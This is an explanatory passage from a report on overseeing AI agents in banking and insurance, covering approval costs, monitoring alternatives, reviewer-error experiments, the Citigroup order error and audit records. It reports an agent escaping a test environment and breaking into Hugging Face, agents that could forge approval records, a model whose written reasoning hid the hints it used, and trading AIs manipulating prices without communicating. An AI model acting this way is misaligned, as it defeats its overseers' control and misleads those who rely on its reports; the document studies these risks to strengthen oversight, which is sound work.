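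The FSB's June draft also gave a reason other than speed, which is that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. Suppose the treasury agent takes 200 steps to prepare a payment and gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If its errors are independent, about 18% of payments contain a mistake. A reviewer who sees only the finished payment may miss it, but checking every step would mean 1.2 million checks a day. At five seconds each, the checks would take 278 people.

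Firms have made a similar case. At three roundtables the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants felt that agents challenged the whole idea of a human in the loop (Bank of England, 2026). Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. In June, members of a consortium run by the Bank and the FCA observed that firms widely rely on a human in the loop but that this may not be practical everywhere, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They suggested "wargaming", or simulating bad outcomes to see how a system reacts to unexpected data. They also discussed "execution boundaries", controls that separate a language model's reasoning from the fixed code that carries out its actions.

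GFMA asked the FSB to avoid wording that could require human oversight in every case. For lower-risk and internal uses, its members think automated controls, alerts and independent testing may work better than manual steps that add nothing. They also want supervisors to judge oversight by whether it is effective, not by whether a review step exists.

Banks save money if they need fewer reviewers, so their opinion should carry somewhat less weight. But GFMA's test is a good one, and it is just as hard for alternatives to approval to pass. In the British survey, 94% of firms that completed the full version had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Firms should have monitoring in place before they use it to replace approval.

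People who want to keep approval for high-risk actions, however, can argue that it is worth the cost. Each review costs £2.60 and the insurer's large payments average £900,000, so checking them pays for itself if it stops one entirely wrong payment in about 340,000. The agent makes 15,000 large payments a year, so stopping one wrong payment every 23 years would be enough. For small payments, which average £1,500, reviewers would have to stop one in about 570. The estimate leaves out the cost of delay and assumes the insurer never recovers the money, but only a very large error in either would change the result for the large payments.

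中财网's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026) mentions, among recent incidents that have worried policymakers, an OpenAI agent that escaped from a controlled test environment in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident supports keeping people involved but not relying on approval alone, since an agent able to do that might also bypass the approval queue.

British consumers are wary too. Only about 2% are comfortable with AI making fully autonomous decisions for them, according to a July panel hosted by the trade association techUK (2026). That figure concerns decisions about people's own money, and few respondents would have been thinking of an insurer's payments to garages. The panel's speakers agreed that human oversight was non-negotiable, though firms needed to rethink what it meant in practice.

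The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Breeden doubts approval of *all* agent actions, which hardly anyone defends. FSB executives question the human in the loop, but the FSB also recommends approval triggers for high-risk uses. The two sides still disagree about how much credit a supervisor should give a firm for having reviewers. Accountability is a poor substitute for approval when the money can't be recovered, because it mainly determines who answers for the loss. But people can't approve a market maker's orders, and a firm whose examiner asks for this will either refuse or pretend to comply.

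Approving each order would also miss the dangers between firms that Better Markets raised. In a Wharton study that simulated AI programs trading with one another, the programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating, just by repeatedly responding to each other's trades, 凤凰网 reports. In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined the risk of herding among agents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Members of the Bank's consortium thought some slow-moving errors might become apparent only when someone compares several firms.

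### Substitutes for reviewing each action

A firm that can't review every action has five main alternatives. The table applies them to the treasury agent.

| Substitute | What it catches | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the mandate | Wrong goals and excessive permissions | Hours per mandate, plus testing | Bad decisions within the limits |
| Approve in batches | Duplicates and odd patterns | Less than one reviewer for 540 payments | One bad payment hides among many |
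| Delay before release | Faults that someone notices in time | Later payment, and someone to watch | Nobody looks |
| Check a sample | Widespread faults | Two thirds of a reviewer for 60 payments | Rare errors, and money already gone |
| Second AI system | Suspicious payments of any size | About two reviewers, plus the system | Both systems make the same mistake |

**Approving the mandate** is the only one of the five that also works for a market maker, because software then enforces the limits on every order. People put their effort into testing the mandate before use. GFMA points out that approval before deployment is not enough for a system whose effective capabilities can change afterwards, so the firm also has to monitor the agent as it runs.

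**Batching** saves time because the reviewer compares similar payments side by side. Reviewing the 540 payments between £10,000 and £250,000 one by one would keep six reviewers busy. Reviewing them in 27 batches of 20, at ten minutes a batch, takes 270 minutes, or three quarters of one person's day. That leaves 30 seconds per payment, which is enough to notice two identical amounts to the same builder but not to open both invoices. Batches work best when the payments in them are alike. The reviewer must also be able to remove one payment and release the rest, or she will be tempted to approve a doubtful payment so that the other 19 go through.

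**A delay** gives people a chance to object without requiring them to approve. If the insurer holds each of its 5,400 small payments for two hours, then by Little's law about 1,800 of them, worth £2.7 million, are in the queue at any moment of a six-hour payment day. If an alert reveals a fault, the treasurer can still stop all the queued payments. But a payment goes out if nobody objects, even if nobody has looked at it, so the insurer should use a delay only for payments that no approval trigger has selected. A delay is useless in fast trading because the market will have changed by the time the order is sent.

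**Sampling** takes little reviewer time, and Debevoise recommends it for checking AI-influenced investment recommendations. The treasurer's daily sample of 60 small payments is good at finding widespread faults, but if only one of the 5,400 has a forged invoice, the sample has about a 1% chance of including it.

A second AI system can check all 6,000 payments and flag suspicious ones for people to review. Suppose 60 payments are wrong, and the system flags 90% of those and 2% of the good ones. About two reviewers could handle the 54 bad payments and 119 good ones it flags, but it would miss the other six bad payments. The Asian Banker reports that some members of IOSCO are experimenting with "AI as a judge".

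The 90% figure is the most doubtful, because the same forged invoice may fool both systems. Buying the two systems from different suppliers helps, but few firms know enough about what they buy to be sure the systems won't make the same mistakes. In the British survey, only 24% said they deeply understood their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about security, according to 凤凰网. A firm should test the monitor on payments it already knows the agent got wrong.

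All five also give people less practice. The law firm Burges Salmon, writing about the Cambridge survey, mentions the risk of "collective forgetting", in which staff no longer know how to intervene by hand. The insurer could have its reviewers take turns checking ordinary payments as well as flagged ones, so they remember what a normal invoice looks like.

The treasurer can combine these substitutes. She could approve the mandate and have people review the 220 or so payments a day that her triggers select, a sample of 60, and the monitor's 173. Even with no overlap, that makes 453 reviews a day, or full-time work for five people. To keep the queue short and cover absences, she needs a team of about eight instead of 79.

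## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A firm can have enough reviewers and still let errors through. A reviewer with four minutes for each payment has time to spot a wrong account number but may still approve the payment. Experiments suggest that this happens often. It has also happened at a large bank, where a trader checked an order they had just typed and let an error through.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

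On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The order screen accepted either a value in dollars or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

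Before going on, the trader checked one figure, which normally showed the value of the order. A price feed had failed, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by minus one and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of the 711 as hard blocks and the rest as soft warnings. One soft warning, at the bottom of the list, concerned the size of the whole basket, but it showed no value because the feed had failed. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them.

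| Check | Who or what made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the order screen | Trader | Accepted a wrong figure |
| Soft warnings | Trader | Overrode all of them |
| Hard limits on each order | Software | Blocked 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation, showing about $196 billion | Trader | Clicked OK |
| Entry to the trading algorithm | Software | Blocked 7 orders worth $7 billion |
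| Controls during trading | Software | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Live monitoring | Two teams | Did not alert the trader in time |
| Risk screen, at 09:07 | Trader | Found the error and cancelled at 09:10 |

Software blocked or suspended orders worth $418 billion, or 94% of the basket. The algorithm was also spreading its sales over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after it started. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200, and the PRA fined it £33,880,000 for failings that went back to 2018.

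The trader's three checks before trading stopped nothing. The automatic checks did much better, but Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. The New York desk had used one since 2013, and the same limit in London, set at New York's $4 billion, would have stopped every order.

The trader was unlikely to notice the mistake, since people tend to see what they meant to type. A second person might have questioned the $196 billion figure. But two monitoring teams independent of the trader did not intervene in time. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team did not send an email until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

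The trader found the error while checking something else. The risk screen showed a position of minus $800 million and growing, when it should have shown about plus $1.1 billion. This time the trader had a figure in mind that did not come from the faulty order.

### How often people approve the wrong thing

The largest experiment on people approving an agent's actions is in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

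Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and an insurer's reviewer has more to lose than the testers did if she approves a bad payment. She also handles about 90 payments a day, so she would reach her fiftieth request early in the afternoon.

People do better when they see more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 proposed actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data several steps earlier. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

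| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens may be due to chance. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The improvement from the first screen to the third was much larger. Still, volunteers with the best screen approved about a quarter of the harmful actions, in a test where half of all actions were harmful. In a real queue nearly all actions are fine, which makes it harder for reviewers to stay suspicious.

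*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which writing rules in advance did not make people stricter. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, while people who first set standing rules blocked about 40%. Of their 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask before acting, but they then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. For instance, 32% of the people who reviewed everything let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, compared with 61% of the people whose own rules sent the purchase back to them for approval.

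Some of these actions were probably welcome, since most participants in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. But the result is still a concern for a treasurer who writes a mandate and sends every exception to a reviewer, because the reviewer may assume that the mandate has already dealt with the dangerous cases.

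Automation bias varies widely between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave people an identification task with an AI adviser. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, cadets at the US military academy West Point followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, and members of the public 18.2%. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did a task from their real job. Many of the other participants were online workers, who had little reason to check carefully.

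Professionals can lose that reason too. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications with the help of AI. Recruiters given a better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those given a worse one. If the same holds for payments, an insurer that upgrades its agent should test its reviewers again.

In these experiments, people missed between 8% and 86% of the errors. The tasks varied so much that a firm can't assume any of these rates applies to its own reviewers.

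### Should a rule rely on reviewers at all?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, took results like these as a reason to distrust human oversight requirements. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also argued that the requirements make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty systems and letting agencies blame the employees overseeing them. He proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that people can oversee a system before using it.

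Later work accepts much of this diagnosis but keeps a human reviewer. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that people serve purposes besides correcting errors, such as taking responsibility or slowing a process down, and they want the law to specify which purpose it intends. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers are fallible and need checking themselves. The British assurance company EthicAI, in its *Response to Consultation* to the FSB, asks firms to define the reviewer's function before giving her authority, and to judge oversight by what happened to customers.

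Green wrote about governments, where officials often disagree about what the right decision was. Payments are easier to judge, because an account number either belongs to the garage or doesn't. An insurer can therefore meet Green's demand for evidence at little cost by giving its reviewers some wrong payments and counting how many they refuse.

### Planting errors in the queue

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports this advice from the consultant Leigh Coney, who suggests that companies periodically inject errors into AI output and track whether reviewers detect them. It is advice, without results from a bank that has tried it. For the insurer's treasury agent, whose triggers send about 220 payments a day to reviewers, a test could run like this:

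1. Build 100 false payments from errors that have really happened, such as a changed account number, a duplicate invoice, an extra zero or an inflated repair bill. Some should be hard to spot.
2. Mark them where neither the reviewers nor the agent can see the mark, and make the payment system block them even after approval. Test that block first, so that no test data stays live as it did at Knight Capital.
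3. Add five a day to the queue for 20 working days, at random times and spread evenly over the reviewers.
4. Tell the reviewers that tests take place, but not when.
5. For each false payment, record the decision, the reason the reviewer gave, the time she took and whether she opened the invoice. If she refuses a forged account because the scan was blurred, she was lucky.
6. Show each reviewer what she missed. Coney suggests sharing the team's results anonymously.

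If the reviewers catch 90 of the 100, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is roughly 83% to 94%. If 2% of the 220 real payments are wrong, a team that catches 90% of them still lets about two wrong payments through each week. The test gives the treasurer the estimate she needs to decide whether that is acceptable.

Results for one reviewer are much less certain. With five reviewers, each gets 20 false payments a month. A reviewer who catches 18 has an interval of 70% to 97%, and one who catches 16 has an interval of 58% to 92%. The two may be equally good, so nobody should lose a bonus over one month's figures. After a year, each reviewer will have checked enough false payments to compare their results.

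Comparing hours can be more useful, because the insurer can pool all the reviewers:

| Part of the reviewing day | False payments | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours | 34 | 33 | 97% |
| Middle two hours | 33 | 31 | 94% |
| Last two hours | 33 | 26 | 79% |

The difference between seven misses at the end of the day and one at the start could still be due to chance, but it matches the pattern Anthropic saw in long sessions. The treasurer should repeat the test and move the largest payments to the morning in the meantime.

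She should also count the good payments that reviewers refuse. A nervous team could catch all 100 errors by refusing half of all payments, but suppliers would soon complain. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, approvals of harmful actions fell by 31 points and approvals of legitimate ones by about six, a trade-off most treasurers would accept.

A test like this probably overstates how well reviewers normally catch errors. They know that tests are running, and the false payments make errors more common than usual, which helps keep them alert. That effect is also a reason never to stop testing. Airports project images of weapons onto their X-ray screens both to test screeners and to keep them alert. The test also covers only errors that someone at the insurer thought of, so a 90% score is weak evidence that reviewers would catch a new kind of fraud.

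A trading desk should run its tests on a copy of the order screen, because a fake order in the live system could sell real shares if a single block failed. One test order could repeat the Citigroup mistake, with a plausible number in one field and an absurd total in another.

### Why a reviewer can approve 98% and be right

Many firms will look first at the approval rate, since every queue records it, and the FSB has suggested studying patterns of approvals and overrides. The rate is easy to misread. Suppose three reviewers each handle 1,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong:

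| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong payments caught |
|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully and makes no mistakes | 98% | 20 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses one payment in ten at random | 90% | About 2 |

The perfect reviewer's approval rate is only two percentage points away from the useless one's. The third reviewer looks the strictest but does almost no good. If only one payment in 1,000 were wrong, the careful reviewer would approve 99.9% of payments, and nobody could tell from her approval rate that she wasn't simply approving everything.

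Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone does not show that people are careless. When the agent presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. They can reject a plan over taste as well as safety, but the gap suggests that people still read what they consider worth reading. The stronger evidence of carelessness is that most testers approved the planted command.

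People who approve fewer individual steps can still be monitoring the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often when something seems wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers that repeated approval may come from fatigue rather than preference. A system that learns from a person's past approvals could therefore reflect only her fatigue, not what she wants to approve.

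An approval rate near 100% is therefore a reason to check how long reviews take and how many planted errors the reviewer catches. If she approves 99.8% of payments, takes a median of 12 seconds and catches 4 of 20 planted errors, the insurer has found rubber-stamping. If she approves the same share but takes a median of three minutes and catches 19, the triggers are probably sending her too many good payments, and the treasurer should change them.

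Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or misused files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. An insurer's reviewers shouldn't be able to turn on automatic approval.

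### Designing the review

#### The reason for the hold

A held payment should reach the reviewer with the rule that stopped it and the fact to check, for example "Account number changed on Tuesday, not yet confirmed by phone". In 31 of the incident reports, the request for approval did not show the user what the command would do. Citigroup's pop-up instead gave the trader hundreds of reasons and no total. A better one would have shown the value of the basket first and required a separate decision on each type of warning. The Financial Conduct Authority thought good pop-ups make a trader "pause, reflect and appropriately review" an order.

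Lending offers the best evidence from finance. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which some loan officers could see which factors had driven an algorithm's recommendation. Those officers did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better when to disagree, because they could spot cases in which its reasons contradicted each other. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, as Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Too much disagreement made decisions worse. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report an experiment at an Asian microloan company in which evaluators made better decisions when they had both explanations and plenty of information about the borrower.

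Explanations can also give reviewers false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record an agent shows of its work. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new design, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In the same project, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The approval screen should therefore show facts from the payment system and the original invoice, and leave out the agent's account of how carefully it worked.

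#### The agent's answer comes second

People are more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists this effect, called anchoring, among the problems of current agents. EthicAI recommends that reviewers in critical cases record an independent assessment before seeing the machine's decision.

A payment reviewer has to see the agent's recommendation eventually, because it is the payment she is approving. But the insurer could show her the invoice alone and have her type in the amount and account number before she sees the agent's figures. If the agent has read £26,000 as £260,000, the two entries differ and the software holds the payment. At one extra minute per payment, this would add an hour a day for the 60 payments above £250,000.

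The evidence for this step is indirect, because none of these experiments tested it on payments. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, but that information about the patient's context helped. For a reviewer of claims payments, that context would be the repair estimate and the photographs of the damage. Typing the figures first wouldn't catch a forged invoice, because the reviewer would copy the forged account number just as the agent did.

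#### Fewer reviews, at a steady pace

Adding reviews can make a firm less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that the safest policy sends her fewer than the maximum number of actions. This result comes from a model rather than from observing people, and the best number depends on how fast the reviewer tires. Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with it, though testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness.

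If the treasurer finds that her reviewers' catch rate falls after the sixtieth review of the day, she can cap each of them at 60 and give them other work for the rest of the shift. That requires more staff. Five people can handle 450 reviews a day at 90 each, but at 60 each the same work takes eight, not counting cover for absence. If the budget does not allow that, removing the triggers that seldom lead reviewers to an error is better than asking people to review faster. Coney also recommends rotating reviews among teams, which brings in people who have not yet learned to trust the agent.

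#### Permission to refuse

A refusal should take no more effort than an approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a form with six boxes, tired reviewers will approve. One box for the reason is enough, and the insurer can ask for details later. Citigroup's trader had a different problem, because the only alternative to overriding the warnings was to cancel the whole basket.

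The reviewer's refusals also need to be binding. Under draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, which EthicAI cites, human involvement is meaningful only if the person has the authority, discretion and information to change the outcome. The guidance concerns decisions about individuals, such as credit decisions, but the same test suits payments to garages. If a claims manager releases refused payments twice a week, the reviewer will stop refusing them.

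Pay and targets also matter. Wolters Kluwer also asked the US bank professionals in its survey which human factor most endangered their AI safeguards. The most common answers were automation bias (34%) and misaligned incentives (27%). Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. The insurer could drop its target for payments per hour and instead reward reviewers for the share of planted errors they catch, with a deduction for genuine payments they refuse. When a reviewer delays a genuine payment for a good reason, her manager should tell her she was right to ask, even if the builder is angry about the delay.

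## What evidence shows that a checkpoint worked

An insurer whose reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors has good reason to trust them. But an examiner who asks in March about a payment made in December has to rely on the records the insurer kept. These should include the rules in force on the day of the payment, a decision record for each action the agent proposed, and the results of the year's tests. The law already requires firms that trade to keep some of these records, but it requires much less of companies that pay invoices.

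### What brokers and advisers must write down

In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-3 requires a broker to keep a memorandum of every customer order, even if the order was never executed. According to the eCFR, the government's online rulebook, the memorandum must show the order's terms, any change or cancellation, the account, the times of receipt and entry, and the price. It must also identify the employee responsible for the account and anyone else who entered or accepted the order. FINRA's *Notice to Members 01-80* (2001) explains that the names help regulators determine whether individuals broke the rules on selling to customers.

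The rule provides for recording people but not software, so if an agent writes and sends an order, perhaps nobody "entered" it. When an order system can't hold a second name, the broker must produce a separate record of the other people involved if a regulator asks, and FINRA accepts a companion record to the order ticket. A broker could use a similar companion record to list the agent, its version and the person who approved the order. The broker must also mark orders that it placed at its own discretion, so an examiner can easily find the ones that a supervisor should have approved under FINRA's Rule 3260.

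The portfolio manager selling 100,000 shares probably works for an investment adviser, which is subject to a different SEC rule. Her firm must keep, for five years, a memorandum of each order that names the person who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. If the agent chose the time and price, the firm should name whoever approved the order or the mandate and add the agent's identifier.

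Until 2023, brokers that kept electronic records had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) describes the alternative, a time-stamped audit trail that must record every change and deletion, identify who made each change where applicable, and let the broker recreate the original. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) notes that the trail has to cover the daily record of purchases and sales, but not each update to the underlying information during the day. By the same reasoning, an agent that repeatedly redrafts its plan before sending an order may leave a protected record of the order but not of the drafts.

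In Europe, RTS 6 requires a firm to record each material change to its trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. High-frequency firms must also keep order records for five years, in a format set out in an annex to the regulation.

No comparable rule covers the insurer's payments to garages. British company law requires day-to-day entries of money received and spent. Those entries would show that £166,667 went to the builder but not that anyone approved the payment, so the insurer has to design the rest of the record itself.

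### Naming the person or the algorithm

Investment firms in the EU and Britain report each trade to their regulator, normally by the end of the next working day. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), known as RTS 22, sets out what each report must contain. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm in the firm that made the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the one responsible for execution. The regulation's stated reason is that either a person or an algorithm may be responsible for market abuse.

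Suppose a European investment firm uses an agent to manage a client's shares at its own discretion. The entries depend on who chose what:

| What happened | Field 57, investment decision | Field 59, execution |
|---|---|---|
| A manager chooses the share and the amount, and the agent chooses times and prices | The manager | The agent's code |
| The agent chooses everything within its mandate | The agent's code | The agent's code |
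| The agent chooses everything and a manager approves each order | Whichever is primarily responsible | Whichever is primarily responsible |

If a client instead sends the firm an order with every detail specified, perhaps through the client's own agent, field 59 contains the code "NORE" and field 57 is normally empty.

The third row is difficult because each field holds only one identifier, so the report can't show that an agent proposed the trade and a person approved it. For execution, RTS 22 requires the firm to choose between them consistently, using criteria it set beforehand. For investment decisions, the rule in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* covers a choice between several people but doesn't mention a person and an algorithm together. ESMA's reporting guidelines apply the same test of primary responsibility to algorithms,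 and let the firm decide under its own governance who is responsible for execution.

A sensible rule would be for the firm to name the manager only if she saw the evidence and could have changed the share or the amount, and otherwise to name the agent. A firm that enters one trader's identifier for 3,000 orders in an eight-hour day is reporting that she took primary responsibility for an order about every ten seconds. Firms may still be tempted to name a person every time because it looks like stronger control.

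Field 59 is also a poor guide to which trades involved an algorithm. For this field, ESMA's reporting guidelines describe an algorithm as a system that executes "without human intervention", which suggests that when a person approves a trade, the report should name that person. Yet ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats trading as algorithmic even if a trader authorises each order. An order can therefore be subject to all the controls in RTS 6 and still carry a person's identifier in the report, so an examiner who searches the reports for algorithm codes would miss it.

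The identifying code must be unique to each set of software code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reuse it for another. RTS 22 doesn't specify whether an agent needs a new identifying code when its supplier replaces the model. The firm could reasonably issue one whenever the change is big enough to require new tests, and keep a list that connects each identifying code to a model, a set of instructions and a mandate. A firm that uses someone else's software must still report. ESMA (2020) treats a firm that trades through another investment firm's execution algorithm as if it had sent that firm an order.

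The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) cuts UK transaction reports from 65 fields to 52 in April 2028 but keeps the two that identify decision makers. When a trading venue reports for a member that has no reporting duty itself, it will no longer have to name the person who made the member's decision. It will enter the code "NPEX" for a person but must still identify an algorithm. For a foreign firm's trade in London, the FCA may then receive the agent's code but have to ask for the name of anyone who approved the trade.

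### A record of three payments

FINRA's guidance goes further than these rules. It suggests that firms may store logs of prompts and outputs, and track which model version they used and when. It also warns that an agent's many steps can make an outcome hard to trace. A firm could follow these suggestions and still have logs that nobody can use, so an examiner needs a short record of each action, backed by the full logs.

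The table shows such records for the insurer's treasury agent on one December morning. The details are invented.

| Field | Automatic | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number, time | 10418, 09:14:07 | 10977, 10:02:31 | 11260, 11:20:45 |
| Agent identity | Treasury agent 1, model release 6, instructions version 22 | The same | The same |
| Mandate | Version 7, signed by the treasurer | The same | The same |
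| Proposed action | Pay £1,480 to a garage | Pay £166,667 to a builder | Pay £260,000 to a hospital |
| Data and tools used | Invoice, approved claim, payment history | Second of three invoices, fire claim, repair contract | Scanned invoice, approved claim |
| Checks run | Value £1,480, limit £250,000; payee total £1,480, limit £250,000; known account | Payee total £333,334, limit £250,000 | Value £260,000, limit £250,000 |
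| Trigger | None | Running total | Value |
| Reviewer | None | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 5 |
| Time taken | None | Waited 11 min, reviewed for 5 min 10 s | Waited 18 min, reviewed for 3 min 40 s |
| Decision and reason | Released by rule | Approved, because the total fits the repair contract | Refused, because the invoice is for £26,000 |
| Outcome | Bank confirmed at 09:14:12 | Total checked again, paid at 10:18:44 | Not paid; correct payment is record 11302 |

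The automatic payment needs its checks recorded most carefully, because no person looked at it. The record needs to include the limit as well as the result. If someone had raised the limit to £25 million by mistake, the check would still have passed, and only the recorded limit would show why. When there was no reviewer, the reviewer field contains "None", since an empty field might mean that the software had lost the name.

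Different systems should fill in different fields of the record, because an agent that could write the whole record could report an approval that never took place. The agent supplies the proposed action, the login system the reviewer's identity, the payment system the checks and times, and the bank the outcome.

The insurer should also save what the reviewer saw when approving or refusing a payment. In the Citigroup case, an investigator with only a log reading "warnings overridden by trader" would have concluded that the trader had ignored a correct figure, when the order screen had displayed a wrong one.

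Ramasamy Seranthaiya, a software architect who answered the FSB's consultation in a personal capacity, would also include what the system did not consider. If the agent never opened a note in the claim file saying that the builder's work is in dispute, a list of the documents it did open would still look complete. The payment system can record which documents in the file the agent didn't open, but it can't list evidence that nobody added to the file.

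### The agent's own reasons

An agent can also explain in writing why it proposed each payment. The explanation can help an investigator decide where to look, but it is weak evidence of the cause. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the explanation can be plausible without describing what led to the action. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. That model is now old and the questions weren't about payments, but a firm would still need to run its own tests before treating an agent's explanations as accurate.

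When several agents are involved, each agent's account may be accurate and still not explain the result. For example, one agent might read invoices and another pay them. The first reads "£26,000, disputed" and passes on only the amount. The second then pays what appears to be a valid invoice within its limits. Seranthaiya calls each agent's account "narrative explainability" and contrasts it with "forensic explainability", the ability to reconstruct what every agent received, left out and passed on. The insurer would find this error only if it had stored the message between the two agents.

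*Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* notes that reviewers usually get the final output or a compressed summary, without the intermediate steps and tool calls. Even with the full logs, an examiner with a sample of 60 payments can't read every step. A firm might offer a second AI model's summary of the logs, but according to the same paper, AI checkers tend to pass outputs that are well written but wrong. The examiner should therefore start with amounts, times and limits, which anyone can compare, and open the full log when these don't match.

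### What tamper-resistant logs and replay can prove

Someone could hide a missing approval by adding it to the log afterwards. Write-once storage makes this difficult, as does a hash chain, in which software computes each record's hash from that record and the previous record's hash. If an employee later alters record 10977, the hashes of that record and every record after it change. The insurer could still recompute the chain from that point, so it should send the last hash of each day to an outside party such as its auditor. An examiner can then compare those hashes with the ones in the insurer's log.

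A match proves only that nobody has changed the records since that day. A false entry at 10:18 would still match. The chain also can't show a payment that the system never logged, or whether Reviewer 3 read the invoice or lent a colleague her password.

Replay means rerunning the decision from stored inputs, without a live connection to the bank. It works very well for the automatic checks. The limit for a payee was £250,000 and the total was £333,334, so the software must hold the payment on every replay. If it doesn't, either the software has changed or the stored inputs are wrong.

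Replaying the agent is less conclusive, because a language model can give different answers to the same request and the supplier may have withdrawn the version that the insurer used. A replay also cannot show what happened inside the model during the original run in December. If the insurer runs the hospital's invoice through the agent twenty times and it reads £260,000 in seventeen of those runs, the scan or the model's reading of it is probably at fault, and the insurer should look for similar scans among the payments that went out automatically. If the agent reads £26,000 every time, the cause remains unknown.

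### Evidence that builds up over the year

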